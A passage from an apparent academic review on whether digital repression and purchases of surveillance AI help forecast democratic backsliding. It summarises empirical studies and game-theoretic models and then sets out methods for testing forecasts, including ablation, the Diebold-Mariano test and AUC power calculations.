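Researchers can avoid using the same raters for digital repression and democracy by taking data from other organisations. Freedom House's staff score internet freedom separately from V-Dem, but testing their scores against Freedom House's own democracy ratings would bring back the problem. Records of shutdowns and trade deals depend less on anyone's opinion of a government. They may still be biased, since activists probably look hardest for shutdowns in countries that already have a reputation for repression.

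## Do digital repression and surveillance AI come before backsliding or follow it?

Even with better data, a technology variable would be useful for forecasting only if it changed before democracy declined or revealed something that other predictors miss, such as what a leader intends to do.

Surveillance technology can help forecast backsliding without causing it. If presidents who plan to take over the courts tend to buy facial recognition cameras first, the purchase is a useful warning even if the cameras play no part in the takeover. Digital repression could also harm democracy and still be useless to a forecaster, if governments adopt it only after they have weakened the courts and the press.

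### How digital tools could weaken a democracy

Digital tools make surveillance and censorship cheaper. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) point out in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about one spy for every 66 citizens, and that most dictatorships could never build such an organisation. A government can now buy surveillance systems abroad and train a small group of officials to use them, and AI can search huge amounts of text and images for criticism.

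Cheaper surveillance can in turn prevent protests, because police who read an opposition group's messages can arrest the organisers before anyone marches. Rulers have good reason to fear protests, which ended 16 percent of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000 and 23 percent of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. Over the same periods, the share ended by coups dropped from about a third to about 9 percent.

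Governments can also manipulate information. According to *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a framework for studying digital dictatorship, Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman use the term "informational autocrats" for rulers who hold power by manipulation instead of terror or ideology. An elected leader who stays popular in this way may win enough votes to change the constitution. Generative AI makes false images and recordings cheap to produce, but George and Klaus (2026) report in *AI and Democracy* that some researchers think it affected the 2024 elections less than people had feared. They also describe how a court in Romania annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election, which a Russian operation using AI and other digital tools had reportedly influenced. Feldstein's Digital Repression Index would miss a campaign like this because it counts only false information that a country's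 own government and parties spread.

Digital repression can also weaken the people and institutions that hold leaders to account. Online censorship cuts journalists off from their readers, and surveillance can expose their sources. But a leader who has already weakened the courts faces fewer legal limits on spying and censorship, so backsliding may instead lead to digital repression. *Digital Authoritarianism* reports that democracies tend to turn to digital repression under illiberal leaders, which is consistent with both directions.

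### Digital repression in dictatorships

Most of the cross-national evidence on these questions comes from countries that were already dictatorships. Frantz and colleagues studied dictatorships from 2001 to 2017 and combined six of the Digital Society Project's ratings into an index of digital repression. The ratings cover social media censorship, social media monitoring, social media shutdowns, internet filtering, internet shutdowns, and state-controlled alternatives to social media.

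One study compared each year's protests with the previous year's digital repression. The lag matters because experts rate a whole calendar year at once. After protesters overthrew Tunisia's ruler, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, in 2011, the experts' ratings of digital repression for that year fell sharply. Without a lag, low repression would have looked like a cause of the uprising, when the uprising had caused the low rating.

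The main estimates compare each dictatorship with itself over time to remove lasting differences between countries. They also control for the government's digital capacity, population, the leader's years in office, the years since the last protest and how much people used domestic online media. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation.

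| Outcome in the following year | Effect of a one-unit rise | Typical level |
|---|---|---|
| At least one protest of 50 or more people | 4–6 points less likely | 58 percent |
| Amount of protest | 6–10 percent lower | — |
| Fall of the regime, comparing different dictatorships | About 1.3 points less likely | 3.7 percent |
| Fall of the regime, comparing each dictatorship with itself | Close to zero, not significant | 3.7 percent |

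The effect on protest is clear but small. A forecaster who learned that a dictatorship had raised its digital repression by one unit would lower the estimated chance of any protest from 58 to about 53 percent.

Part of the effect could come from the natural course of protest waves, since governments often tighten controls after a large wave and large waves tend to subside anyway. Cambodia, Frantz and colleagues' main example, illustrates the problem. After a fraudulent election in July 2013, thousands of people demanded a new vote. The government responded with force, temporarily blocked Facebook in August and closed internet cafes in one province in December. It set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet in late 2014 and passed a restrictive telecommunications law in late 2015. Recorded protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the movement was already fading by July 2014,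 before the two later measures, and the violence may explain some of the decline. The main model accounts for the years since the last protest but not for the size of the previous year's protests.

An opposite bias arises because governments tighten controls when they expect trouble, which makes digital repression look less effective than it is.

Cambodia shows that digital repression can come before a measured decline. V-Dem dates the country's current episode of autocratization to 2015, two years after the Facebook block. A forecaster who followed internet controls would have had a warning, though the violence against protesters gave the same one at about the same time. But Cambodia had been a dictatorship since 1979, according to the list that Frantz and colleagues use, so it is weak evidence about how democracies begin to decline.

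Frantz and colleagues also asked whether digital repression replaces violence or accompanies it, and found that increases in digital repression went with increases in political killings and torture. A government that can stop protests quietly may have less need for them, but surveillance may also help it find the people it wants to hurt. In Egypt, for example, the government put software on dissidents' phones that let it read their files and follow their movements, and it arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result.

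The researchers also used a Granger causality test to check whether digital repression or violence came first. The test measures whether past levels of one variable help to predict the other, beyond what the other's own past already predicts. Past digital repression helped to predict violence, but past violence did not help to predict digital repression. This is the closest thing in the study to a forecasting result, but it is weaker evidence than a back-test because it measures how well a model fits the past. V-Dem's experts rated both variables, so shared pessimism could account for part of the link, and the researchers sensibly used a measure of violence from outside V-Dem as a check.

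The evidence that digital repression helps dictatorships survive is weak. Dictatorships with more digital repression were about a third less likely to fall in a given year, but this result was not statistically significant in two more standard models. When a dictatorship increased its digital repression, its chance of falling hardly changed. With only 41 regime collapses in the data, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The difference between countries may also arise because secure regimes have more time and money to build digital controls, in which case stability comes before digital repression.

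### Who buys surveillance AI, and when

Purchases of surveillance AI show timing better, because each deal has a date. Beraja and colleagues built their list of deals from public sources, and their 2025 version covers 2008 to 2021. They started with 1,300 references in a 2019 report by Feldstein on the spread of AI surveillance. Software extracted the exporter, importer and year from each reference, and research assistants checked the results, confirming 313 trade deals. The team then searched the websites and press coverage of every firm in the report, and of 2,878 surveillance AI firms in a financial database. This produced 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries.

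The list depends on what companies and the press make public, so it misses secret sales. It also includes ordinary security equipment and purchases by businesses. One entry is a German company's security system for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao.

The analysis covers the 100 largest economies and divides them using the Polity scale. It counts countries that score 7 or more as mature democracies and groups weak democracies with autocracies. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country.

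| Deals per country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies buy more surveillance AI in total, largely because they are richer. Weak democracies and autocracies are slightly more likely than mature democracies to buy it, and about 22 percentage points more likely to buy it from China, but only after adjusting for the size of each economy, the distance between countries and trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics.

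The researchers then compared the timing of purchases with that of political unrest, which they measured with a database of events collected from news reports. In weak democracies and autocracies, a purchase of Chinese surveillance AI was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely in a year with one standard deviation more unrest. Purchases were not already rising before the unrest, and they were no higher one or two years later. The same pattern appeared in purchases of Chinese weapons, but not in mature democracies, purchases of American surveillance AI, or imports of other advanced technologies from China.

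This is good evidence that unrest leads these governments to buy surveillance AI, but yearly data cannot show whether a contract in the same year as protests came before or after them. The measure of unrest also includes coercion, threats and arrests. One example headline from Beraja and colleagues is about police in Laos arresting eight activists who were planning a protest. Some of the "unrest" is therefore the government's own crackdown, and the purchase may be part of the same crackdown.

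If governments buy surveillance AI after unrest, data on those purchases may add little for a forecaster who already has monthly news about protests. The data would help if they showed which governments respond to protest by building up surveillance rather than, for example, by negotiating.

Beraja and colleagues also looked at whether elections got worse between 2005–2007 and the end of the period, around 2020. Their dataset records, for example, whether the opposition could run and whether the media were biased. Among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw a larger decline. Purchases one standard deviation higher were associated with a fall of 0.53 to 0.70 on the election index, which is roughly the index's standard deviation among such countries. Purchases of American surveillance AI were associated with a similar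 decline, though that estimate is less certain, so the pattern is not unique to Chinese technology.

Among 45 mature democracies there was no consistent decline. The estimates ranged from a fall of 0.16 to a rise of 0.29, depending on the control variables. A forecasting model should therefore let the effect of surveillance AI vary by regime type.

The researchers suggest that the purchases and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a government's move towards greater political control. They do not conclude that the purchases caused the decline. Their main comparison covers well over a decade, so it cannot show which came first. A country whose elections worsened in 2009 and that bought cameras in 2018 looks the same as one that bought the cameras first.

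A second test is closer to a forecast. It compares purchases in years of high unrest with the change in election quality over the next two years, and again shows a decline. But a country already in decline usually keeps declining, regardless of what it buys. To test whether purchases predict a new decline, researchers would have to look only at countries whose elections had not yet begun to worsen. They would also have to separate weak democracies from autocracies, since only democracies can backslide.

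Surveillance AI may also help existing autocracies last. One of the 21 weak democracies and autocracies with above-median purchases during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 with below-median purchases. If purchases made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about one time in nine.

### Better technology helps both sides

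Protesters use phones and social media too, so the effect of better technology is hard to predict. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) uses game theory to work out what happens when technology makes both repression and protest easier.

In their model, an authoritarian government chooses how much effort r to put into preventive repression, meaning surveillance, censorship and other steps to stop an opposition from organising at all. At the same time, the opposition chooses how much effort p to put into organising. S(r) is the chance that the government stops the opposition early, and G(p) is the chance that an opposition it has not stopped brings it down. The government falls with probability:

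Chance of falling = [1 − S(r)] × G(p)

Repression by the government and resistance by the opposition both take resources, and better technology reduces the amount each requires. The government represses more when it expects a determined opposition, but the opposition tries less hard when it expects more repression.

A simple version shows how this works. Suppose that S(r) = r and G(p) = p, and that the two sides' costs are r²/2t and p²/2t, where t is the level of technology. The government does best by choosing r = t × p, and the opposition by choosing p = t × (1 − r). Solving the two equations gives:

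r = t² ÷ (1 + t²) and p = t ÷ (1 + t²)

| Level of technology (t) | Preventive repression (r) | Opposition effort (p) | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 22 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 32 percent |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25 percent |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8 percent |

Repression rises at every step, but the government's chance of falling rises at first and then drops. Dragu and Lupu prove more generally that better technology always increases preventive repression but can either help or hurt the government's chance of survival. A forecasting model that assumes the effect on survival always runs in the same direction would get some countries wrong.

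Repression rises even if the technology helps only the opposition. In the example, if t stays at 0.5 for the government but doubles to 1 for the opposition, the government raises its repression from 0.20 to 0.33, but its chance of falling still goes up from 32 to 44 percent. More digital repression can therefore be a sign that a government feels threatened.

The balance between governments and their opponents may have changed over time. Dragu and Lupu (2022), in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, note that governments are sometimes slower to learn how to use a new tool but can then put huge resources behind it. *Modelling temporal dynamics* (2023), which covers 151 countries, supports this. It found that growing internet use in non-democracies led to more protests between 1990 and 2010 but not between 2010 and 2020. A model trained on the earlier period would have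 learned a pattern that no longer held. The change may have been less sharp than those dates suggest, though. Mobile phone subscriptions still had a small positive effect on protests after 2010, and an earlier study by Nils Weidmann and Espen Rød found that cities in autocracies with more internet traffic had fewer protests even between 2005 and 2012.

Russia was slow to adopt digital repression. Its government left the internet fairly free until 2012, then began to censor it more aggressively after large protests in 2011 and 2012, organised partly on Facebook. In 2019 it passed a law to help it cut off the domestic internet from the rest of the world. In Frantz and colleagues' data, Russia is a dictatorship from 1993. Tight control of the internet came almost two decades later, far too late to help forecast the loss of democracy.

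Among dictatorships, too, greater technological capacity does not always mean more covert repression. Daminov compared 83 non-democratic regimes and notes that some technologically advanced ones seldom use it, while some less developed ones use it much more.

The government in Dragu and Lupu's model is authoritarian from the start, so the model is about how a regime keeps power and doesn't explain why an elected leader would begin to dismantle a democracy. It may apply better to the later stages of backsliding, when the opposition can no longer rely on fair elections to remove the government.

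### Preventing protests also makes them harder to forecast

In March 2011, Zimbabwe's authorities learned that the opposition planned a march. They sent out riot police and arrested organisers, and no march took place. In August 2018, Zimbabwean soldiers fired on crowds after a disputed election. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) calls the first response prevention and the second suppression, and argues that prevention changes how predictable protest is.

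In their model, the opposition can plan a protest publicly or, at some cost, in secret. The government watches for signs of a plan and blocks the protest if:

probability of protest > cost of blocking it ÷ loss if it goes ahead

If a protest would harm the government four times as much as blocking it would, the government blocks any protest with more than a 25 percent chance of happening, so only protests it thought unlikely go ahead. Now suppose that better surveillance and cheaper internet shutdowns make blocking less damaging to the government, and the threshold drops to 5 percent. The government then gave every protest that still happens a chance of 5 percent or less. If an outside forecaster knows no more than the government, no more than about 5 percent of its warnings would be right, however good its model, because the government would already have blocked the protests that were easy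 to predict.

This limits forecasts of protest and could affect forecasts of democratic decline too. Many models use protests as a predictor, including the news-based models that forecast coups and attacks on courts. A month may have few protests because people are content or because the police have arrested the organisers, and a count of protests doesn't show which. A model trained on years when protests usually came before a crisis could wrongly predict stability when the police have prevented protests.

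Dragu and Lupu similarly warn that if governments get better at preventing protests, soldiers will shoot fewer protesters, and a human rights record may appear to improve because people cannot protest. Frantz and colleagues found more torture and killing alongside digital repression. Both could be true if governments use less violence against crowds and more against individuals they have identified.

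A measure of preventive repression could show which quiet countries are really stable, so a technology variable could plausibly add information that other predictors miss, even if it doesn't change before backsliding begins. Andirin and colleagues built such a measure from security alerts that a risk management company sent to its clients between 2010 and 2019. The alerts often announce protests in advance, so a month without an announced protest counts as a sign of prevention. The measure matched known periods of martial law and emergency rule well, including some months when protests did take place. It covers all kinds of prevention, so it can't separate digital methods from physical ones such as police roadblocks.

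They also found that international sanctions followed suppression but not prevention, which is easy for outsiders to miss. Governments with more money from higher commodity export prices used more prevention but no more suppression. Resource income might therefore carry some of the same information as a digital repression index, so a fair test of the index would include both.

### Which institutions weaken first?

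Researchers disagree about whether democratic backsliding follows a common order. If leaders always attacked the media before the courts and elections, control of the media or the internet would be an ideal early sign.

Wunsch and Blanchard (2022), in *Patterns of democratic backsliding in third-wave democracies*, followed 79 countries that became democracies from 1974 onwards, from their first transition to 2020. They tracked three kinds of safeguard (elections, checks by courts and parliament, and the freedoms of expression, association and the media) and grouped countries whose safeguards had changed in similar ways. They found "no universal template", as democracy collapsed completely in some countries, while in others the damage stayed within one kind of safeguard. But attacks on the media and free expression were central to several types of decline, and tended to lead to broader attacks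 on democracy.

Researchers who compared the eight countries where democracy declined most between 2010 and 2020 also found that governments typically restricted the media, academic freedom and civil society before they interfered with elections. But the researchers chose those countries because of that decline, so the comparison can't show how often similar restrictions aren't followed by democratic decline.

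Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*. They studied 69 episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021, and compared 31 indicators in pairs to see which tended to fall first. On average, checks by courts, parliament and other oversight bodies weakened first, followed by the media and civil society, and then elections. They updated the study in 2025 with data up to 2022, which gave 63 episodes.

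The two conclusions are compatible because many countries can depart from the average order. If leaders attacked the courts first in 60 of 100 countries and the media first in the other 40, the courts would come first on average, but a forecaster who assumed that order everywhere would be wrong about 40 countries.

The order also varies by country and period. In the 2022 study, the media and civil society tended to weaken early in countries with long experience of democracy. The United Kingdom's recent decline, largely in freedom of expression, fits this pattern. In recent decades, checks on the executive and the quality of elections have tended to weaken earlier in an episode than before. Some of the evidence predates the internet, so it is of little use for placing online censorship in the order.

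Even a consistent order would not necessarily help forecast the start of a decline, because these studies mostly describe what happens once it is under way. The index V-Dem uses to identify episodes includes freedom of expression, so a serious attack on the press, online or offline, may itself start one. The index does not include the independence of the courts, which could weaken for a year or two before an episode formally begins. At least on this definition, court independence is therefore a more promising early sign than freedom of expression.

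Internet controls may be more useful for forecasting which declines will end in the breakdown of democracy, since that forecast is made after the decline has begun. Here, too, other signs have more support. Sato and colleagues found that episodes that ended in breakdown differed from the rest mainly in their early losses of executive oversight, the legislature's power to investigate, and the independence of the body that runs elections. Episodes that began with these losses typically ended in breakdown.

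## How can one tell whether a technology variable improves a forecast?

Digital repression tends to rise alongside political violence, press censorship and pressure on the courts, and forecasting models already have data on all of these. A technology variable can therefore track democratic decline closely without improving the forecast. To test whether it does, researchers have to make the same forecasts with and without the variable and compare the errors. Checking whether the variable is statistically significant or ranks high in "importance" is quicker, but either check can give the wrong answer.

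### Significant variables can forecast badly

A coefficient is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce an association that strong. With enough data, even a tiny association will be significant. Suppose half of 7,000 country-years have some online censorship and half have none. An adverse regime transition occurs in 5 percent of those with censorship and 3.6 percent of those without. The difference is highly significant, with a p-value of about 0.004. Yet a forecaster who knew only about the censorship would have an AUC-ROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, and a Brier score only 0.1 percent better than that of someone who gave every country the average rate.

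A model with many statistically significant variables can still forecast poorly on real data. James Fearon and David Laitin's model of civil war, one of the most cited in political science, is an example. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, used it to forecast the civil wars that began between 2000 and 2009. When they counted only probabilities above 50 percent as warnings, the model predicted 2 of the 33 wars. With a threshold of 10 percent, it predicted 15 but also gave 256 false alarms. Its Brier score was 0.029, slightly worse than the score of about 0.025 from always forecasting the average rate.

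The test by Ward and colleagues was harsh in one respect, because it added up each country's risk for every year without a war, so the probabilities for peaceful countries kept climbing. Fearon and Laitin had also set out to explain civil wars rather than to forecast them. But policy advice often relies on statistically significant variables, which is why Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, argued that conflict researchers paid too much attention to significance and too little to prediction. Similarly, *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015) reports that gene variants with significant links to complex diseases have done little to help doctors make predictions for individual patients.

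A researcher who keeps only significant variables may also drop useful predictors. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* points out that a small dataset may not have the power to show that a useful predictor is significant. This could easily happen here, because technology data cover short periods and backsliding is rare.

### Why importance scores mislead

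Random forests have no coefficients, so researchers usually rank the variables by importance. In one common method, permutation, the researcher shuffles one variable's values among the rows, so that Denmark might receive Iran's score for internet filtering, and measures how much worse the forecasts become.

Shuffling a variable creates combinations that no real country has, such as free newspapers and independent courts alongside almost total internet filtering. The model was not trained on such cases, so its forecasts for them may be wildly wrong, and these errors raise the variable's importance score. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) concludes that permutation misleads when the model is flexible and its predictors are correlated, as is true of most models in this field. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows,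 for linear models, that a useless variable correlated with a useful one keeps a misleading importance score however large the test set becomes. Importance scores can also be too low, since overlapping variables may split the credit.

The better method is to remove the variable and retrain the model. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for medical researchers, suggests this for judging whether to add a new biomarker to routine tests. A technology variable is similar because it also has to add something to the measurements people already take.

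Removing a whole group of variables, such as the Digital Society Project's 35 indicators, is a better test than shuffling their values, even if the researcher retrains the model after shuffling. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) found that the two methods give almost the same accuracy for a single variable, because the trees do not use one column of noise. With many columns of noise, some splits have only noise to choose from, which makes the forecasts worse whether or not the original data were useful.

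### The ablation test, step by step

An ablation test compares two versions of a model that differ only in whether they include the variable. For a technology variable and democratic backsliding, it would go as follows:

1. Choose the event, the countries and the forecast period in advance. One possible target is the start of an autocratization episode in a democracy within two years, judged on a V-Dem release that the researchers name beforehand.
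2. Use the same country-years for both models. The Digital Society Project's data begin in 2000. A baseline trained on data from 1970 would have 30 more years to learn from, and the comparison would mix the effect of the variable with the effect of the extra history.
3. Give the baseline what a forecaster would already know. This includes recent changes in the democracy score, past episodes and standard covariates such as income, the age of the democracy and judicial independence. It should also include ordinary press freedom, or online censorship will get the credit for it.
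4. Train both models only on information available before each forecast, then move forward a year and repeat. Spend the same effort on tuning each model.
5. Score both sets of forecasts against the same outcomes, with the Brier score, AUC-PR and AUC-ROC.
6. Test whether the difference between the scores is larger than chance would produce.

A drawback of the second step is that a baseline trained from 1970 might beat both of the models trained on fewer years. The technology variable would then pass its test but still be of no use to a forecaster. Researchers can check for this by adding the 1970 baseline as a third model. The extra years may not matter much, since Baillie and colleagues found no clear benefit from more than about 17 years of training data when forecasting political instability.

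The third step probably affects the result most. Almost any measure of digital repression will forecast better than guessing, and an index of AI readiness will improve on a baseline that leaves out income. Researchers should also remove technology variables as a group before removing them one at a time, because when ratings overlap, the remaining ones can supply the same information as the one removed.

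### The Diebold-Mariano test

For the last step, forecasters often use a test that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It works on the loss, meaning the penalty each forecast earns, such as its squared error. For each forecast t, the researcher subtracts one model's loss from the other's:

dₜ = loss without the variable − loss with the variable

A positive value means that the variable helped. The test statistic is the average of these differences divided by its standard error:

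DM = average of dₜ ÷ standard error of that average

If the variable makes no difference, the Diebold-Mariano (DM) statistic should be close to zero. In a one-sided test, a value above about 1.64 would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

Suppose the baseline gives a country a 5 percent risk of a transition and the model with the technology variable gives it 10 percent. If a transition follows, the variable reduces the squared error from 0.9025 to 0.81, a difference of 0.0925. If none follows, it increases the squared error by 0.0075. One correct warning therefore offsets about 12 false ones, and raising the risk to 10 percent lowers the average error if more than 7.5 percent of such countries have a transition. The average therefore depends heavily on the few countries that had a transition.

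The standard error is hard to estimate. Forecast errors in neighbouring years tend to be similar, so a naive calculation overstates the certainty of the result. Researchers usually correct for this by including the covariances between nearby errors. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that when forecasts look several steps ahead and the sample is small, the corrected variance estimate is often negative. A true variance cannot be negative, so the test has no usable standard error. Two-year forecasts tested over a short period can have this problem. Countries also influence one another, as they did in the Arab uprisings, so 170 forecasts for the same year are not 170 independent tests.

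In an ablation test, the larger model contains the smaller one, so if the extra variable is useless, the two are almost identical. Both the average difference and its standard error then shrink towards zero, and the ordinary test, which divides the first by the second, can be too cautious and miss a real improvement. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, modify the test by adding a small random disturbance to the top and bottom of this fraction.

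Average accuracy over many years can also hide changes in how well a predictor works. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi 2019) reviews cases from economics in which a predictor worked for a while and then stopped. Oil prices, for example, helped predict stock prices in the 1970s but later lost their importance. Rossi recommends measuring accuracy period by period. This makes sense for technology variables too, since internet use seems to have affected protest differently before and after 2010, although it leaves even fewer events in each period.

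### Removing one link at a time

Three researchers at the University of Notre Dame have applied the Diebold-Mariano test to V-Dem's democracy data, and they call their method a forecast-necessity test. *Beyond Coefficients* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) describes the method, and *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data* (Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova, 2026) uses it to re-examine an earlier model of how countries become democratic.

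Their forecasts come from a neural model with a simple overall structure:

forecast of variable j = bⱼ + Σ fᵢⱼ(last eight years of variable i)

Here bⱼ is a constant and each fᵢⱼ is a small neural network that turns the recent history of one variable into a contribution to the forecast of another. Unlike in a linear model, a contribution can curve or change direction as the variable changes, but the contributions are still added together. A researcher can therefore remove the link from, say, literacy to democracy by subtracting one term, without changing the rest of the model, and measure how much worse the forecasts become.

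Coppedge and colleagues analysed 113 countries from 1900 to 2001 with 23 variables. Five of these, such as average temperature and distance from a natural harbour, hardly change, so they serve only as predictors. That leaves 396 possible links between variables. When they deleted each link in turn, 160 passed the Diebold-Mariano test. About 20 would be expected to pass by chance if none mattered.

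The size of a link's contribution often did not show whether the link was necessary. The largest contribution in the system, from electoral democracy to nonviolent protest campaigns, failed the test of necessity, while much smaller ones passed. Kuskova and colleagues had found the same in data for 139 countries, where only the lower-scoring of two predictors of voting rights was necessary.

Their example also shows the limits of significance testing. Deleting the necessary predictor raised the forecast error by less than 0.004 percent. The odds of such a consistent increase arising by chance were below one in 60 million, but it was too small for a forecaster to notice. Coppedge and colleagues partly deal with this by adding a second cut-off, which keeps only the links whose removal makes the forecast substantially worse. This leaves 84 of the 160 links. The number depends on the random starting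 point of the neural network, and ranged from 59 to 84 over five runs, with 49 links appearing in all five.

The flexible model's average squared error was 0.203, about 10 percent lower than the best linear model's 0.227. The linear models had the same variables and the same eight years of history, so the gain did not come from extra data.

However, the figure probably makes the neural model look better than it is. Coppedge and colleagues used the same tenth of the data to choose the best version of the network and to report its error. They chose the linear model's penalty on that data too, but from only five settings, whereas they could pick the network's best point from 1,000 rounds of training. The error is also an average over 18 outcomes, including economic growth and protest campaigns, and it measures how well the model predicts next year's level. A model can predict levels well and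 still miss the year in which a stable democracy starts to decline.

The necessity tests were not strict forecasts either, because the test cases came from the end of the combined data file rather than from each country's last years, and some had been in the training data. Coppedge and colleagues disclose this and report that their main findings held for cases outside the training period.

None of the 23 variables is a technology variable. They cover political institutions, social movements, protest campaigns, the economy, literacy, religion, ethnicity and geography. The dataset ends in 2001 and the Digital Society Project's data begin in 2000, so it could hardly have included digital repression. The other study uses 16 components of V-Dem's democracy indices from 1990 to 2024. A researcher could add the Digital Society Project's ratings for the years since 2000 and repeat the analysis.

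Such an analysis would also require retraining the model after each deletion. The Notre Dame researchers delete a link without retraining, and they acknowledge that the remaining parts might have adapted. If a model divides its weight between internet filtering and press censorship, which usually occur together, deleting the filtering term makes the forecasts worse, so filtering passes the test. But a retrained model might put more weight on press censorship and forecast just as well. An ablation test with retraining shows whether a forecaster needs the variable, not just whether this particular model uses it.

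### How large a gain could a test detect?

Backsliding is so rare that even a careful test might miss a useful variable. The following example is hypothetical.

Suppose that researchers test two models on ten years of forecasts for 170 countries, or 1,700 forecasts. At a 4 percent base rate, 68 of these are followed by an event and 1,632 are not. The baseline has an AUC-ROC of 0.85, the score that V-Dem reported for its regime-transition model. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of such a score:

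SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁ × n₀)}

Here A is the AUC-ROC, n₁ is the number of events and n₀ is the number of non-events. Q₁ is the chance that two random events both rank above one random non-event, and Q₂ is the chance that one random event ranks above two random non-events. A common approximation is Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A), which gives 0.739 and 0.781 in this case. The standard error is then about 0.03, so the baseline's true score could plausibly be between 0.79 and 0.91.

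The comparison between the models is more precise than that, because both models forecast the same countries and tend to make the same mistakes. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) takes this correlation into account. If the two scores have the same standard error and a correlation r:

SE of the difference = SE × √[2 × (1 − r)]

If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference is about 0.013. A gain must then be about twice that, or 0.026, to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5 percent level. With no correlation, it would have to be about 0.082, which is a strong reason to test both models on the same country-years.

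Even if the variable's true benefit were exactly 0.026, the test would detect it only about half the time, because the measured gain would fall below the threshold as often as above it. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the true benefit would have to be about 0.037, enough to raise the AUC-ROC from 0.85 to almost 0.89.

Overlapping forecast windows make the problem worse. When two-year forecasts are made every year, each transition counts as an event in two of them, so the 68 events come from about half as many transitions. The second row of the table avoids this by using five separate two-year periods. The third uses three separate periods from 2019 to 2024, the years for which forecasters could have used Digital Society Project ratings made at the time.

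| Illustrative test | Events | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant gain in AUC-ROC | Gain detected 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten yearly forecasts, overlap ignored | 68 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| Five separate two-year periods | 34 | 0.019 | 0.037 | 0.052 |
| Three separate periods, 2019–2024 | 20 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.068 |

For comparison, the Barcelona team's largest gain from training on a second kind of event was 0.02. A technology variable that improved forecasts by that much would be useful, but none of these tests could reliably detect the gain. The test becomes more sensitive if the two models agree more closely than the example assumes, though a variable that hardly changes the forecasts is unlikely to improve them much.

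A result that isn't significant therefore does not show that the variable is useless. In the first version of the test, a measured gain of 0.01 would be consistent with anything from a loss of 0.016 to a gain of 0.036, and researchers should report that range. They could also get more information from each country by forecasting the size of the change in its democracy score as well as whether a transition occurs. Rossi mentions a more general objection, which Diebold himself has raised, that holding back data for a forecast test wastes some of it, so a test on the full data may be better at detecting a particular feature of a model. For backsliding, tests on the full data are useful for deciding which variables to include in a forecast test, but they can't replace it.

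### How such a test can go wrong

An ablation test can also show a convincing but false gain. The most obvious cause is a predictor that contains part of the outcome, as a rating of website blocking does when the outcome is a fall in the Electoral Democracy Index. Having the same coders rate both adds to the problem. To avoid the overlap, researchers could repeat the test with an outcome that leaves out expression and the media, such as the quality of elections. A yearly rating can also reflect the event itself, as Tunisia's did in 2011, so the variable needs a one-year lag.

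Missing data can change which countries the test covers. Coppedge and colleagues began with 18,604 country-years and ended with 5,166, mainly because they dropped rows in which any variable was missing. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a forecasting test may lose important cases this way, because small, poor or war-torn states often have both gaps in their data and a higher risk of crisis. If the baseline covers every country and the technology model covers only those with good data, the technology model may score better because its cases are easier. Using the same reduced list for both makes the comparison fair, but the result then applies only to the countries on that list. Researchers should report which countries and how many transitions they lost.

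The third danger is trying many variables and reporting the best. *P values and the search for significance* gives the example of ten useless predictors that are unrelated to one another. The chance that at least one appears significant at the 5 percent level is 40 percent. For 35 such variables, the number in the Digital Society Project, it would be 83 percent. The project's indicators are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 5 percent. A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent by the number of tests, as Kuskova and colleagues recommend for screening many links. In the first version of the power example, correcting for 35 separate tests would raise the smallest convincing gain from 0.026 to about 0.042.

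Combining the variables into an index doesn't remove the problem. *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals* (Novy-Marx, 2015) shows that investment strategies built from several signals can look very successful on past data even if the signals are worthless, because researchers choose the direction of each signal to match past returns. An index of digital repression could have the same flaw if its builders looked at past declines before deciding whether heavy internet regulation should count as good or bad.

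Keeping the test years separate from the training years does not fully prevent over-fitting. Researchers who see a disappointing result usually adjust the model and test it again on the same years, and after enough attempts the model fits those years too. Ward and colleagues, in their work on civil war, call this "second-order over-fitting" and consider it most likely when there are few cases, many variables and short series, all of which are true of the technology data. They put more trust in tests on data that did not exist when the researchers built the model. For a technology variable, this would mean publishing forecasts now from the model with and without the variable, then waiting at least two years to score them.

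## Have technology variables improved accuracy so far?

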